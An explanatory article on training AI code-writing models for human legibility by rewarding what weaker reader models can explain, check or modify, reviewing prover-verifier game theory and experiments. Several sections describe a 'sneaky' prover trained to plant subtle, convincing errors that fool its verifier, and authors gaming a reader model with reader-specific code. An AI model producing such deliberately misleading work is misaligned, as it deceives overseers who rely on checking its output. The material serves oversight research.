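# Training AI to write human-readable code by rewarding what weaker models can understand

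## What the method is and why anyone would use it

Rewarding an AI model for code that weaker models can understand is a proposed way of making AI-written software easier for people to read. A strong language model, the *author model*, writes a program. A weaker one, the *reader model*, then has to explain the program, judge whether it is correct, or change it to meet a new requirement. If the reader succeeds, the author earns a higher score, and training makes it more likely to write programs of that kind. The hope is that people can also work with code that a weaker model can handle. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea on school mathematics and found that people also became better at judging the author's honest solutions, though the same may not be true of programs.

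### How a reward shapes code

Language models first learn to program by predicting text, much of it code that people wrote. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several candidate programs for a task, and the training system runs each one on tests that pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. The results determine a number called the reward, which in the simplest scheme is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward programs more likely.

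*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes, among others, a common family of algorithms that score each candidate program against the rest of its batch. If the model writes eight programs and two pass, the average reward is 0.25, and training favours the two that scored above it. If all eight pass, every program scores exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from the batch, even if some programs are much easier to read than others.

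Two short Python functions make the point concrete. Both count the 1s in the binary form of a whole number, zero or larger.

```python
def count_ones_a(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n &= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count

def count_ones_b(n):
    ones = 0
    for position in range(n.bit_length()):
        bit = (n >> position) & 1
        if bit == 1:
            ones += 1
    return ones
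```

The second function counts the way a person would by hand, checking each binary digit in turn and adding one whenever it finds a 1. The first uses a trick that Peter Wegner described in 1960. Subtracting 1 from a number turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and any 0s to the right of it into 1s, and leaves the digits further left unchanged. The `&` operation keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one, so combining `n` with `n - 1` erases the lowest 1 and changes nothing else. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary and 11 is 1011, so combining them gives 1000. The next round combines 1000 with 0111 and gives zero. It took two rounds to reach zero, so 12 contains two 1s.

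Python has had a built-in method for this task since 2021, and a working programmer would use it. The two hand-written versions are useful as an example because they give the same output for every input, so a reward based only on testing outputs gives both the same score.

Correctness and quality are still related in practice, so a model trained on tests may keep some clarity as a by-product. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that AI-written programs that passed a benchmark's tests had better maintainability scores, on average, than programs that failed. The passing programs were also longer, however, and higher correctness did not reliably go with lower complexity. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) warns that a model can produce correct but cryptic code that readers then have to decipher.

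Researchers can also reward other signals. In a review of more than 50 papers, Masud and colleagues sort these into checks by tools (such as whether the program compiles and passes its tests), comparisons with a reference answer, and learned evaluators, which are models that score qualities such as readability. The reader-model reward is closest to the learned evaluators and shares their main weakness, which is that the score depends on a particular model and can shift when that model changes. But the reader model performs a task that can be marked right or wrong instead of giving an opinion.

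### Why people still need to read the code

The first practical reason to use the method is the volume of code that developers produce with AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues review before the code joins the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. AI caused only part of that increase, and the more cautious estimate is that it multiplied a given developer's output by about 1.5. By the end of the period, the company labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

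Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

Someone who doubts that people need to read code can fairly point out that, in the same data, the company did not end up reversing a larger share of its changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence against slow damage, because reversals are a short-term measure and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, don't capture maintainability. The company was also a single, unusually favourable case, and AI use was not randomly assigned.

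The figures do show that human attention has become the scarce resource. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure at a large multinational, through interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590. Among those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. If people will read only part of the code, and read it to understand its purpose, then code whose purpose is quick to grasp is more valuable than it used to be.

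Code review also does more than catch bugs. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. In many of the others, reviewers shared knowledge or suggested better approaches, and a machine that finds bugs does not replace that.

For the safety argument, Kirchner and colleagues imagine a future system that is highly capable and poorly aligned, and whose code is efficient but so opaque that its overseers cannot tell what it does. Tests help only with the behaviour that somebody thought to test. They use small models as stand-ins for people partly because models can read far more than human judges can, and partly because a researcher can vary the gap in ability between author and reader and observe the effect.

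### Tidy, apparently clear, or usable

Kirchner and colleagues call a text *legible* when its reader can understand it well enough to spot any error in it. Legibility in this sense comes in degrees, depends on the reader, and is measured by how well that reader performs tasks. For code, the tasks might be tracing what happens on a given input, finding a bug, or summarising the program's purpose.

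One is tidiness, meaning short functions, consistent names and few branches. Software can score all of these automatically, and the bit-clearing function would score well because it is shorter than the other function and has one fewer branch. But tidiness is weak evidence that people will find code readable. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that automatic readability scores learned from human-written code showed only limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-written Java.

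Those ratings are opinions, and people can believe they understand code when they don't. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 assessments of Java snippets. Participants first said whether they understood a snippet and then answered questions about it. They claimed to understand in 69.5% of cases but got at least half the questions right in only 50.2%. Even that was a low bar, since there were three questions with four options each and random guessing would clear it about one time in six. A training reward based on people's impressions of clarity would inherit this gap between claimed and tested understanding.

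A performance test could use the first bit-counting function with its `&` replaced by `^`, which keeps a 1 only where the two numbers differ. With this change, 12 becomes 7, then 1, and then stays at 1, so the function never finishes. A person who can use the code will work this out, but one who merely found it neat probably won't. This bug appears in QuixBugs, a set of 40 small faulty programs, and *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023) used it as its sample question.

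### Two rival predictions

The method depends on what happens when the reader model meets code like this.

The hope is that weaker models and people struggle with the same things, such as misleading names, hidden assumptions and long chains of dependent steps. If so, an author model that removes these obstacles for the reader model also removes them for people. Training would push the author model to write the plain loop, or at least to add a comment explaining the trick. The resulting gain in human understanding is called *transfer to people*.

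The pessimistic view is that the author model learns the reader model's habits. Bit-clearing is a standard exercise, and *Conversational Automated Program Repair* (2023) notes that researchers have widely used the QuixBugs set, which contains it. A small model may well have seen the trick many times in training and be able to recite its explanation, while many people who see `n &= n - 1` for the first time don't understand it. The reader model would then get a perfect score on both functions, and the reward, like the tests, would not distinguish between them. Worse, the author model may find other forms that suit this one reader model and help nobody else. Such *reader-specific code* would raise the score while human understanding stayed flat or fell.

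Both views predict that the reader model's score will rise during training, so we can only tell which is right by testing the code on human readers.

Evidence is mixed on whether small language models and people find the same code hard to understand. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave small models the same deliberately obscured programs that 50 computer science undergraduates had worked through in an earlier study. Models trained to reason step by step tended to struggle with the same programs as the students. For models tuned to follow instructions or write code, the correlation with the students was close to zero. The study did not train a model to write code that these small models could understand, and such training could weaken any initial agreement between them and human readers.

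### Must code stay readable at all?

Some experienced programmers think it is a mistake to train AI to write human-readable code. Organizations already disagree about whether people should review code written by AI. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM forbids human review in the instructions it gives its coding agents, while guidelines from the software-security foundation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require it for every change.

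Nir Shavit, a professor at MIT, makes the boldest case against readability in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026). Shavit argues that AI-written code looks familiar today because models learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but once they trained against themselves, they produced moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to become similarly hard to explain as models learn to optimise. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people test from the outside, much as physicists study nature, and trusted AI tools would certify that they are correct and safe. Comments and clear structure exist for human maintainers, so Shavit sees little need for them once the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it.

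Shavit and the advocates of legibility training both expect optimisation to make code less clear if nothing in the reward protects clarity, but they disagree about whether protecting it is worthwhile.

Huntley (2026) argues more modestly in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* that people need to understand software but no longer need to read its source code to do so. Huntley wrote a deliberately cryptic function in Haskell, a language few programmers know, and asked a language model to explain it as if to a child, with Python for reference. The model correctly explained that the function puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order, and it supplied a readable equivalent. Getting this explanation took far less effort than learning Haskell.

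Someone who cannot read Haskell could check the explanation by running the function on a few words, and for a function this small that might be enough. In general, an explanation needs to be checked against something independent, because models are known to tend to describe what a program looks like it should do rather than what it does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to working programs and checked whether the model's summary changed accordingly. In one case, a function that should return the smallest item in a collection returned the last one instead, and GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of human-written programs, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change 49.3% of the time, and those of the later GPT-5.2 did so 85.3% of the time.

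That is fast progress and supports Huntley, but these were mostly single functions. GPT-4 did far worse on larger programs, down to 17.3% for those that run several tasks at once, and Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on them. To catch the remaining errors, a reader can compare the explanation with test results, a second model's account, or the code. Tests cover only the chosen inputs, two models may share the same expectation, and comparing with the code works only if somebody can follow it.

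The dispute also affects what the reader-model reward would have to achieve. If Huntley is right, code that a small, cheap model explains correctly is valuable even when people cannot read it, so the method could succeed without making code easier for people to understand. If people must sometimes check the source themselves, the method has to make it easier for them too.

Osmani, who discloses helping to build an AI coding tool, expects the answer to vary by type of software. In Osmani's view, teams can stop reading code line by line once they have another good reason to trust it. How soon that happens depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. According to Anthropic's review of past claude.ai failures, which Osmani cites, an AI reviewer checking every change would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs responsible. The case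 for code that a person can follow is much harder to dismiss for an insulin pump, where fixing a mistake can't wait for the next update, than for a photo filter, where it can.

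## The mathematics experiment behind the idea

Kirchner and colleagues developed the method on primary-school word problems. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to find the father's age. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to follow. They grew longer, included several ways of solving the same problem and, late in training, became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. The researchers wanted to raise accuracy while keeping the working readable.

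The experiment's terms come from the theory of proofs. The author model is the *prover*, and the reader model, which here only judges whether a solution is correct, is the *verifier*.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

The design goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which sought a way for a limited but trusted model to get reliable help from a stronger, untrusted one. In the game, the trusted model, called the verifier, is rewarded for answering yes-or-no questions correctly. The stronger model, called the prover, is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no. Both gain from an informative message when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier, so its messages are useful only as far as the verifier can check them.

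In one of their small test tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The prover saw the whole grid, but the verifier could look at only part of it and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, which the verifier inspected and rejected.

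Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim, while a comparison verifier trained alongside a prover rewarded only for helping rejected none. Training includes an adversary because a verifier exposed only to honest provers has no need to learn to check their claims.

The theory also depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can always guess from how often the answer is yes. Informative messages can then only hurt the prover, so its best strategy is to send noise. If both commit at once, they can get stuck where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover gains nothing by improving them. Anil and colleagues proved that these failures disappear when the verifier fixes its rule first, before it sees the particular question, and the prover responds to that rule.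 Every stable outcome is then a reliable checking procedure, if the verifier can run one.

### What the theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to problems with many possible answers. The prover now picks an answer and writes a solution to support it. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the *sneaky* role, where it is an *adversarial author*, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

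The goal is *checkability*, which has two parts. *Completeness* means that some helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover, including solutions written to fool it.

To state the objectives, let x be a problem, h(x) the helpful solution and s(x) the sneaky one. The verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. E is the average over all problems.

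```text
Verifier minimises:  ½ E[ ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]
Prover maximises:    ½ E[ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x))) ]
```

The function ℓ measures the verifier's error and is zero only when the score matches the truth. The function r is the prover's reward. Its second input indicates whether the solution fits the prover's role, so it is c in the helpful term and 1 − c in the sneaky term. The theory requires that any solution that fits the role earn more than any solution that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, those with higher verifier scores earn more.

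They prove in Theorem 1 that if the verifier commits first, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy.

One half of the proof starts from a checkable system, in which the verifier makes no errors and so can't improve. The helpful solutions are correct and already get full scores. The verifier rejects any wrong solution from the sneaky role, and a correct solution breaks that role and scores even lower. So neither the verifier nor either role can do better by changing its strategy.

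The other half assumes an equilibrium in which the verifier would give some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could then get a higher reward by switching to that solution, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Similar reasoning rules out a helpful prover that gets a problem wrong, and a verifier that rejects the helpful prover's correct solutions.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this definition of completeness mixes how checkable a model's solutions are with how well it solves problems. A model can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to the others. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions.

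Both theorems assume a verifier that can judge every solution perfectly, which no small model can do. Kim and Lee state this openly in their proof. The assumption also obscures what pushes a prover to write clearly. A perfect verifier could solve each problem itself and compare final answers, so it would meet both conditions even if the working was garbled. A prover has to show its reasoning only if the verifier is too weak to manage without it. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a verifier as large as the prover, they got accurate solutions with poor legibility.

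Real models also violate other assumptions of the theorem. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, so the prover can always use the best possible deception. A language model gives different answers to the same problem and finds only the deceptions that its training happens to uncover. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that when such restrictions are relaxed, an equilibrium of the original yes-or-no game need not be a reliable checking procedure, and vice versa. They also note that Kirchner and colleagues trained on this same limited form of exchange, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides.

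The theorem is therefore a reason to try this arrangement of rewards, but it guarantees nothing about the resulting models and does not cover people.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues took problems from GSM, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics questions, and added 100,000 synthetic examples from ChatGPT. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), both models were from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

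Each round begins by training the verifier on solutions from the starting prover and, from the second round on, from the provers of earlier rounds. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, because a verifier that saw mostly correct ones could do well by accepting nearly everything. The verifier is shown a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher. Its scores can be any positive or negative number, while those in the theory are between 0 and 1.

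The next step is to train the prover, a single model that plays a helpful or a sneaky role depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it is told to explain every step in detail. In the sneaky role, the instructions add a "dishonest mode", in which the model must include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and must not point it out. Reinforcement learning rewards each solution according to its verifier score and how well it fits the role.

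In the main run, each round ended once the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Those wrong solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work again. Both models went back to their original parameters before each round, and only the data carried over.

The sneaky solutions changed as a result. OpenAI shows two of the sneaky prover's wrong answers to the problem about Shawna's father, whose correct age is 45. In the first round, the prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss this error, because the mistake is in translating the words into numbers.

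Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions and found the same trend more generally. The worst portion of each wrong solution stayed bad, but the average portion improved over the rounds, so the flaws became confined to one spot.

The verifier also became harder to fool, since the sneaky role needed more and more training steps to find a convincing wrong solution. That could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so the researchers trained separate, purely sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds. These provers also tended to need more training to fool later verifiers. The researchers caution that their attacks were far from exhaustive.

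### How the main reward works

The reward that gave the most legible solutions compares each solution's verifier score with the average for solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average gets a flat −1. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if it fits the role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't.

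Suppose the prover writes four solutions with verifier scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −2.5, and only the second is wrong. The average is zero, so subtracting it leaves the scores unchanged.

| Solution | Verifier score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

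In the helpful role, three of the four solutions are correct, but only one earns a positive reward. The other two are correct but unconvincing, so they earn no more than the wrong one. In the sneaky role, only the wrong solution that the verifier rated above average earns a reward.

This reward breaks the first condition of the theorem. The helpful role loses 0.2 for a wrong solution that scores 0.2 above the average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores slightly below it. The researchers deliberately chose this to put being convincing ahead of fitting the role, and they justify the choice by the results.

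### Why the more principled reward did worse

They also tried a *correctness-gated* reward, which stays closer to the theory. A solution that fits its role receives its verifier score, and any other receives a constant −2, lower than practically any score the verifier gave. In the helpful role, the third solution in the table would now receive −0.5 and the second −2, so a correct but unconvincing solution scores higher than a convincing wrong one.

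Training went less well with this reward. From the first round to the third, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, when it should have needed more. This trend reversed only from the fifth round. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to make them convincing.

The researchers attribute this to the two roles drifting into separate styles. Nearly all helpful solutions are correct and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that can distinguish the two styles can predict correctness without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had warned of this in 2021, using the poker term "tell" for a feature of the prover's messages that gives the answer away. A verifier that relies on a tell looks accurate in training but fails as soon as the prover stops producing it.

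Kirchner and colleagues looked for such tells by training a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They measured how often it ranked a random pair correctly, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the main reward, the small model's score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles were easy to tell apart in every round.

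The difference plausibly arises because the main reward gives the sneaky role nothing for a wrong solution that scores below average, so that role has to imitate whatever the verifier accepts. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers acknowledge that they may have tuned the correctness-gated reward badly or given it too few rounds, and they didn't show people the solutions from that training. The danger would be at least as great in programming, where even the style of the comments could be a tell.

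### How well people could judge the solutions

To test whether the results carried over to people, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to judge solutions to problems from the test set. The contractors had a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. The researchers warned them that they might not have time to read everything. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers capped each person's work at four hours. They left out four people whose judgements were no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements in total.

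The researchers mixed correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, so a contractor who guessed would be right half the time. To make this possible, they dropped every problem for which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, which was about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore cover problems that were moderately difficult for the model, where readers have the most reason to check its solutions.

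Training the model for correctness alone made people slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where solutions most need checking. Some of the decline may be due to length, because the solutions grew longer during training while the time limit stayed the same.

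By contrast, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over successive rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the prover's solutions from before training, even though the prover had become much better at solving the problems. Training against a small verifier therefore kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start, but did not make them more legible. For code, the same result would prevent a decline in readability that reinforcement learning might otherwise cause, but would not make AI-written programs clearer than they are now.

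The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found them harder to judge as the rounds went on, which would mean that tricks developed against a small model also work on humans. But this finding comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have produced the same decline. The human results for two side experiments, one with a verifier as large as the prover and one that rewarded convincingness alone, come from the same pilot. The main results on helpful solutions and on correctness-only training come from the larger study, which mixed the solutions at random.

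### The cost in accuracy

Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover reached 60% accuracy and the model trained only for correctness reached 80%, so the more legible model got about twice as many problems wrong. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from correctness-only training, which would put the starting accuracy at roughly 40%.

This loss is the *legibility tax*, a term adapted from Leike's "performance tax". *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) defines a performance tax as the drop in a model's ability caused by making it safer or better behaved. Leike, a co-author of the mathematics experiment, suggests measuring such a tax by the extra computation needed to make up the loss. If a model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an untaxed model, the tax is 100%. Leike warns that even a 10% tax might be too much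 in a competitive market. A company whose coding model failed twice as often as a competitor's would struggle to sell it on its readability.

The experiment probably overstates the legibility tax. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier, and a style that suits one purpose may hinder the other. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to find the answer in whatever way works best and a second to turn the result into a clear solution.

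Kim and Lee built such a system from much smaller models. Their solver, trained only for correctness, solved 57.0% of 1,024 test problems. A separate translator then rewrote its solutions for a small verifier, while a sneaky counterpart again produced convincing wrong ones. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the combined system scored 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3%.

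That comparison makes the translator look somewhat better than it should. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its low score. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they ran no test with human readers, so it is unknown whether people would judge them any better.

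The conflict between accuracy and legibility also looks less general across a broader set of tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To measure whether the written reasoning was enough to support the answer, they removed the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o mini predict it twice, once with the question in view and once from the reasoning alone. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two predictions agreed.

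On 17 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning became less sufficient during training. In a task on rearranging matrices, it shrank to vague plans while accuracy improved, but in a geometry task it became more concrete, with explicit slopes and intersections. When Yu and colleagues also rewarded the model for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that influenced its answer, both qualities improved and accuracy matched that of correctness-only training.

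This suggests that correctness-only training does not always damage the written reasoning, and that the damage can be repaired without losing accuracy. But Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a strong model as the reader, and reasoning that is sufficient for a strong reader may not be enough for a weak one. They also did not measure human understanding. The only human results in this line of work come from the original experiment, where the tax was large.

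The original comparison has another weakness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A model stopped at 60% accuracy would have been the fairest comparison for the helpful prover. If people had judged its solutions as well as they judged the helpful prover's, the verifier would have added little.

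### What changes when the solution is a program

Kirchner and colleagues list coding as future work, and several features of their experiment depend on the choice of school mathematics.

A school math problem has one right answer, so a computer can label a solution correct or wrong by comparing numbers. A program has to work on every input it might receive, and if the tests miss a bug, the training system will label the program correct. Training then rewards the helpful author for a faulty program and penalizes a reader that spots the bug. Many such cases would teach the reader to overlook the errors that tests miss, which are the ones people most need to find by reading.

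The translator idea becomes harder for the same reason. A translator of mathematics must preserve one number, which anyone can check, but a translator that rewrites an efficient but obscure program as a clear one must preserve its behaviour on all inputs, and often its speed. It could instead leave the program alone and write an explanation beside it, but the code that runs would be no easier to read.

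The 45-second judgement is also a poor model of code review. The contractors saw the whole problem and solution, and a few lines of arithmetic needed no further context. To decide whether a change to a function is safe, a reviewer often has to know how other parts of the system depend on it. A solution that someone can check quickly in isolation may have little in common with a program that fits well into a large codebase.

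Finally, nobody has to modify a solution to a word problem once it has been checked, whereas people who didn't write a useful program may keep changing it for years. The habits that help a reader judge correctness could make those changes harder. In the sample solutions that OpenAI published, the starting model finds the age of Shawna's father in two short steps. After five rounds of training, the model restates each fact from the problem before using it and describes each calculation before doing it. A program in that style might have a comment on every line and a name for every intermediate value. That could help someone who has 45 seconds to look for a mistake, but anyone who later changed the program would have to keep all those comments up to date.

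Hammond and Adam-Day applied the prover-verifier game to programming, with a task in which a weaker model, the verifier, decides whether code meets its specification. The code is fixed before the game begins, and training changes only the messages the models exchange about it. Better messages could help the verifier decide correctly, but they would not make the code easier to read.

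## Turning explaining, checking and modifying into a score

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each program, so a computer must be able to measure how well the reader understands the code. In the mathematics experiment, that number was the verifier's estimate that a solution was correct. Programs allow more demanding tasks because a computer can run them. The reader can explain the author's program, tell it apart from faulty copies, or change it to meet a new request. In most versions of these tasks, the reader's success is measured by *hidden tests*, which are automatic checks of a program's behaviour that neither model sees.

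### Explaining: rebuild the program from its description

Researchers who train models to describe code have typically rewarded them for matching a reference description. Masud and colleagues object that this measures shared wording better than correct meaning. A stricter test is whether another model can rebuild the program from the description. The reader describes the code in plain language, and a second model, which stays fixed throughout training, writes a new program from that description without seeing the original code. If the new program passes the hidden tests, the description contained enough to reproduce the tested behaviour.

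Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, call this measure *round-trip correctness*. If the reader writes N descriptions of a program y and the second model writes M programs from each, the score is the share of rebuilt programs that pass:

```text
EXPLAIN(y) = (1 / NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pass(program j, rebuilt from description i)
```

They used three descriptions with one rebuild each, and capped descriptions at 128 characters so that wordier models gained no advantage. They wanted to compare models, so they kept the code the same and used one model for both steps. A legibility reward would instead keep the models the same and compare programs.

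On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the round-trip scores of seven models correlated closely with their ordinary coding scores (0.96). The best model solved 75.6% of the problems directly, but only 40.2% of the correct reference solutions passed its round trip. Newer models would presumably lose fewer, but a readable program can still score badly if the second model makes a mistake. With these settings, each program takes six model calls, so a batch of eight candidates takes 48.

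The main weakness is that a description can be accurate without showing any understanding. *Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) applied the same scheme to 6,380 explanations by programming students. GPT-4 turned each explanation into code, which was then graded with tests. The grades agreed moderately with those of human graders (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In most disagreements, the scheme passed an explanation that the humans failed. For example, the scheme accepted that a function divides the sum of a list by its length, but the human graders wanted to hear that it finds the average.

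The bit-clearing function has the same loophole. The description "Replace n with n & (n - 1) until it reaches zero, and return the number of rounds" fits within 128 characters. A competent model can rebuild the function from this description, even though it leaves out that the function counts 1s.

Comments are another loophole. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model trained on round-trip correctness could learn to recite the code instead of describing it. Legibility training trains the author instead, which can write a comment for the reader to copy. The round trip would then succeed even if the code itself were unreadable. The trainers could strip comments before scoring, but then the author would get no credit for comments that help people.

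Rebuilding the program takes a lot of compute, but rewarding code whose explanations agree with one another can't replace it, because a model can be consistently wrong. If a reader repeated GPT-4's mistake about the smallest item, from the study by Khatib and colleagues, in all five of its explanations, they would agree perfectly. A misleading function name would make such agreement more likely. Running the rebuilt program beside the original exposes the error because their outputs differ.

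A better way to save money is to ask comprehension questions with known answers. The trainers run the program, record every step, and ask the reader which line runs next or what value a variable holds. The score is the share of correct answers. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to train a model to read code. Half of the reward depended on predicting the program's final output and half on up to ten questions about the steps in between. Together with a warm-up on worked examples, this training raised the model's average score on code-reasoning tests from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above the score of a model more than four times its size.

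For legibility training, the reader would stay fixed and its answers would set the author's reward. However, these questions only test whether the reader can trace the code, which it can do without understanding the code's purpose. For example, a reader can follow `n &= n - 1` from 12 to 8 to 0 without realising that the function counts the 1s in a number's binary form. The questions may even favour this trick over the plain loop, because it takes two rounds for the number 12 instead of four, which gives the reader fewer chances to make a mistake.

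### Checking: tell the program from faulty copies

For the checking task, the trainers make copies of a correct program and plant one small bug in each. They add some harmless variations, such as a renamed variable, so that the reader can't simply reject anything that looks edited. The reader sees the specification and one version at a time, and judges whether that version is correct. Its score is the *balanced accuracy*:

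```text
CHECK(y) = ½ × (share of correct versions accepted + share of faulty versions rejected)
```

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the share of correct versions the reader accepts and the share of faulty versions it rejects, however many of each there are. If nine versions in ten were faulty, a reader that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The two shares correspond to completeness and soundness in the prover-verifier game.

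Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded their helpful prover when the verifier found a correct solution convincing. Here the author gains only if the reader accepts the right versions and rejects the wrong ones, so code that makes every version look plausible earns nothing extra. However, planted bugs resemble accidental ones, so they don't show whether the reader would notice a flaw that an adversarial author had hidden.

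Checking a dozen versions of a program takes a dozen judgements, each of which can be a single word. Checking therefore uses the least compute of the three tasks, unless the reader reasons at length before answering.

Finding planted bugs is a weaker test of understanding when the code is familiar. A reader that has seen the bit-clearing trick many times may notice that `^` is the wrong symbol in that position without working out what the line does, while a reader new to the trick has to trace it. The comparison between candidates is also not quite fair, because the bugs are planted in each candidate's own code and some are easier to spot than others.

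Alternatively, the reader can predict the program's outputs. If the program is correct, a reader that knows the specification can answer without looking at the code, so the trainers ask about faulty copies instead. Suppose the plain loop tests for `bit == 0` instead of `bit == 1`, so that it counts 0s. For the number 8, which is 1000 in binary, the correct function returns 1 and the faulty one returns 3. A reader that relies on the function's name will answer 1. The trainers have to choose inputs on which the two versions differ, which rules out 12 (1100 in binary), because both return 2.

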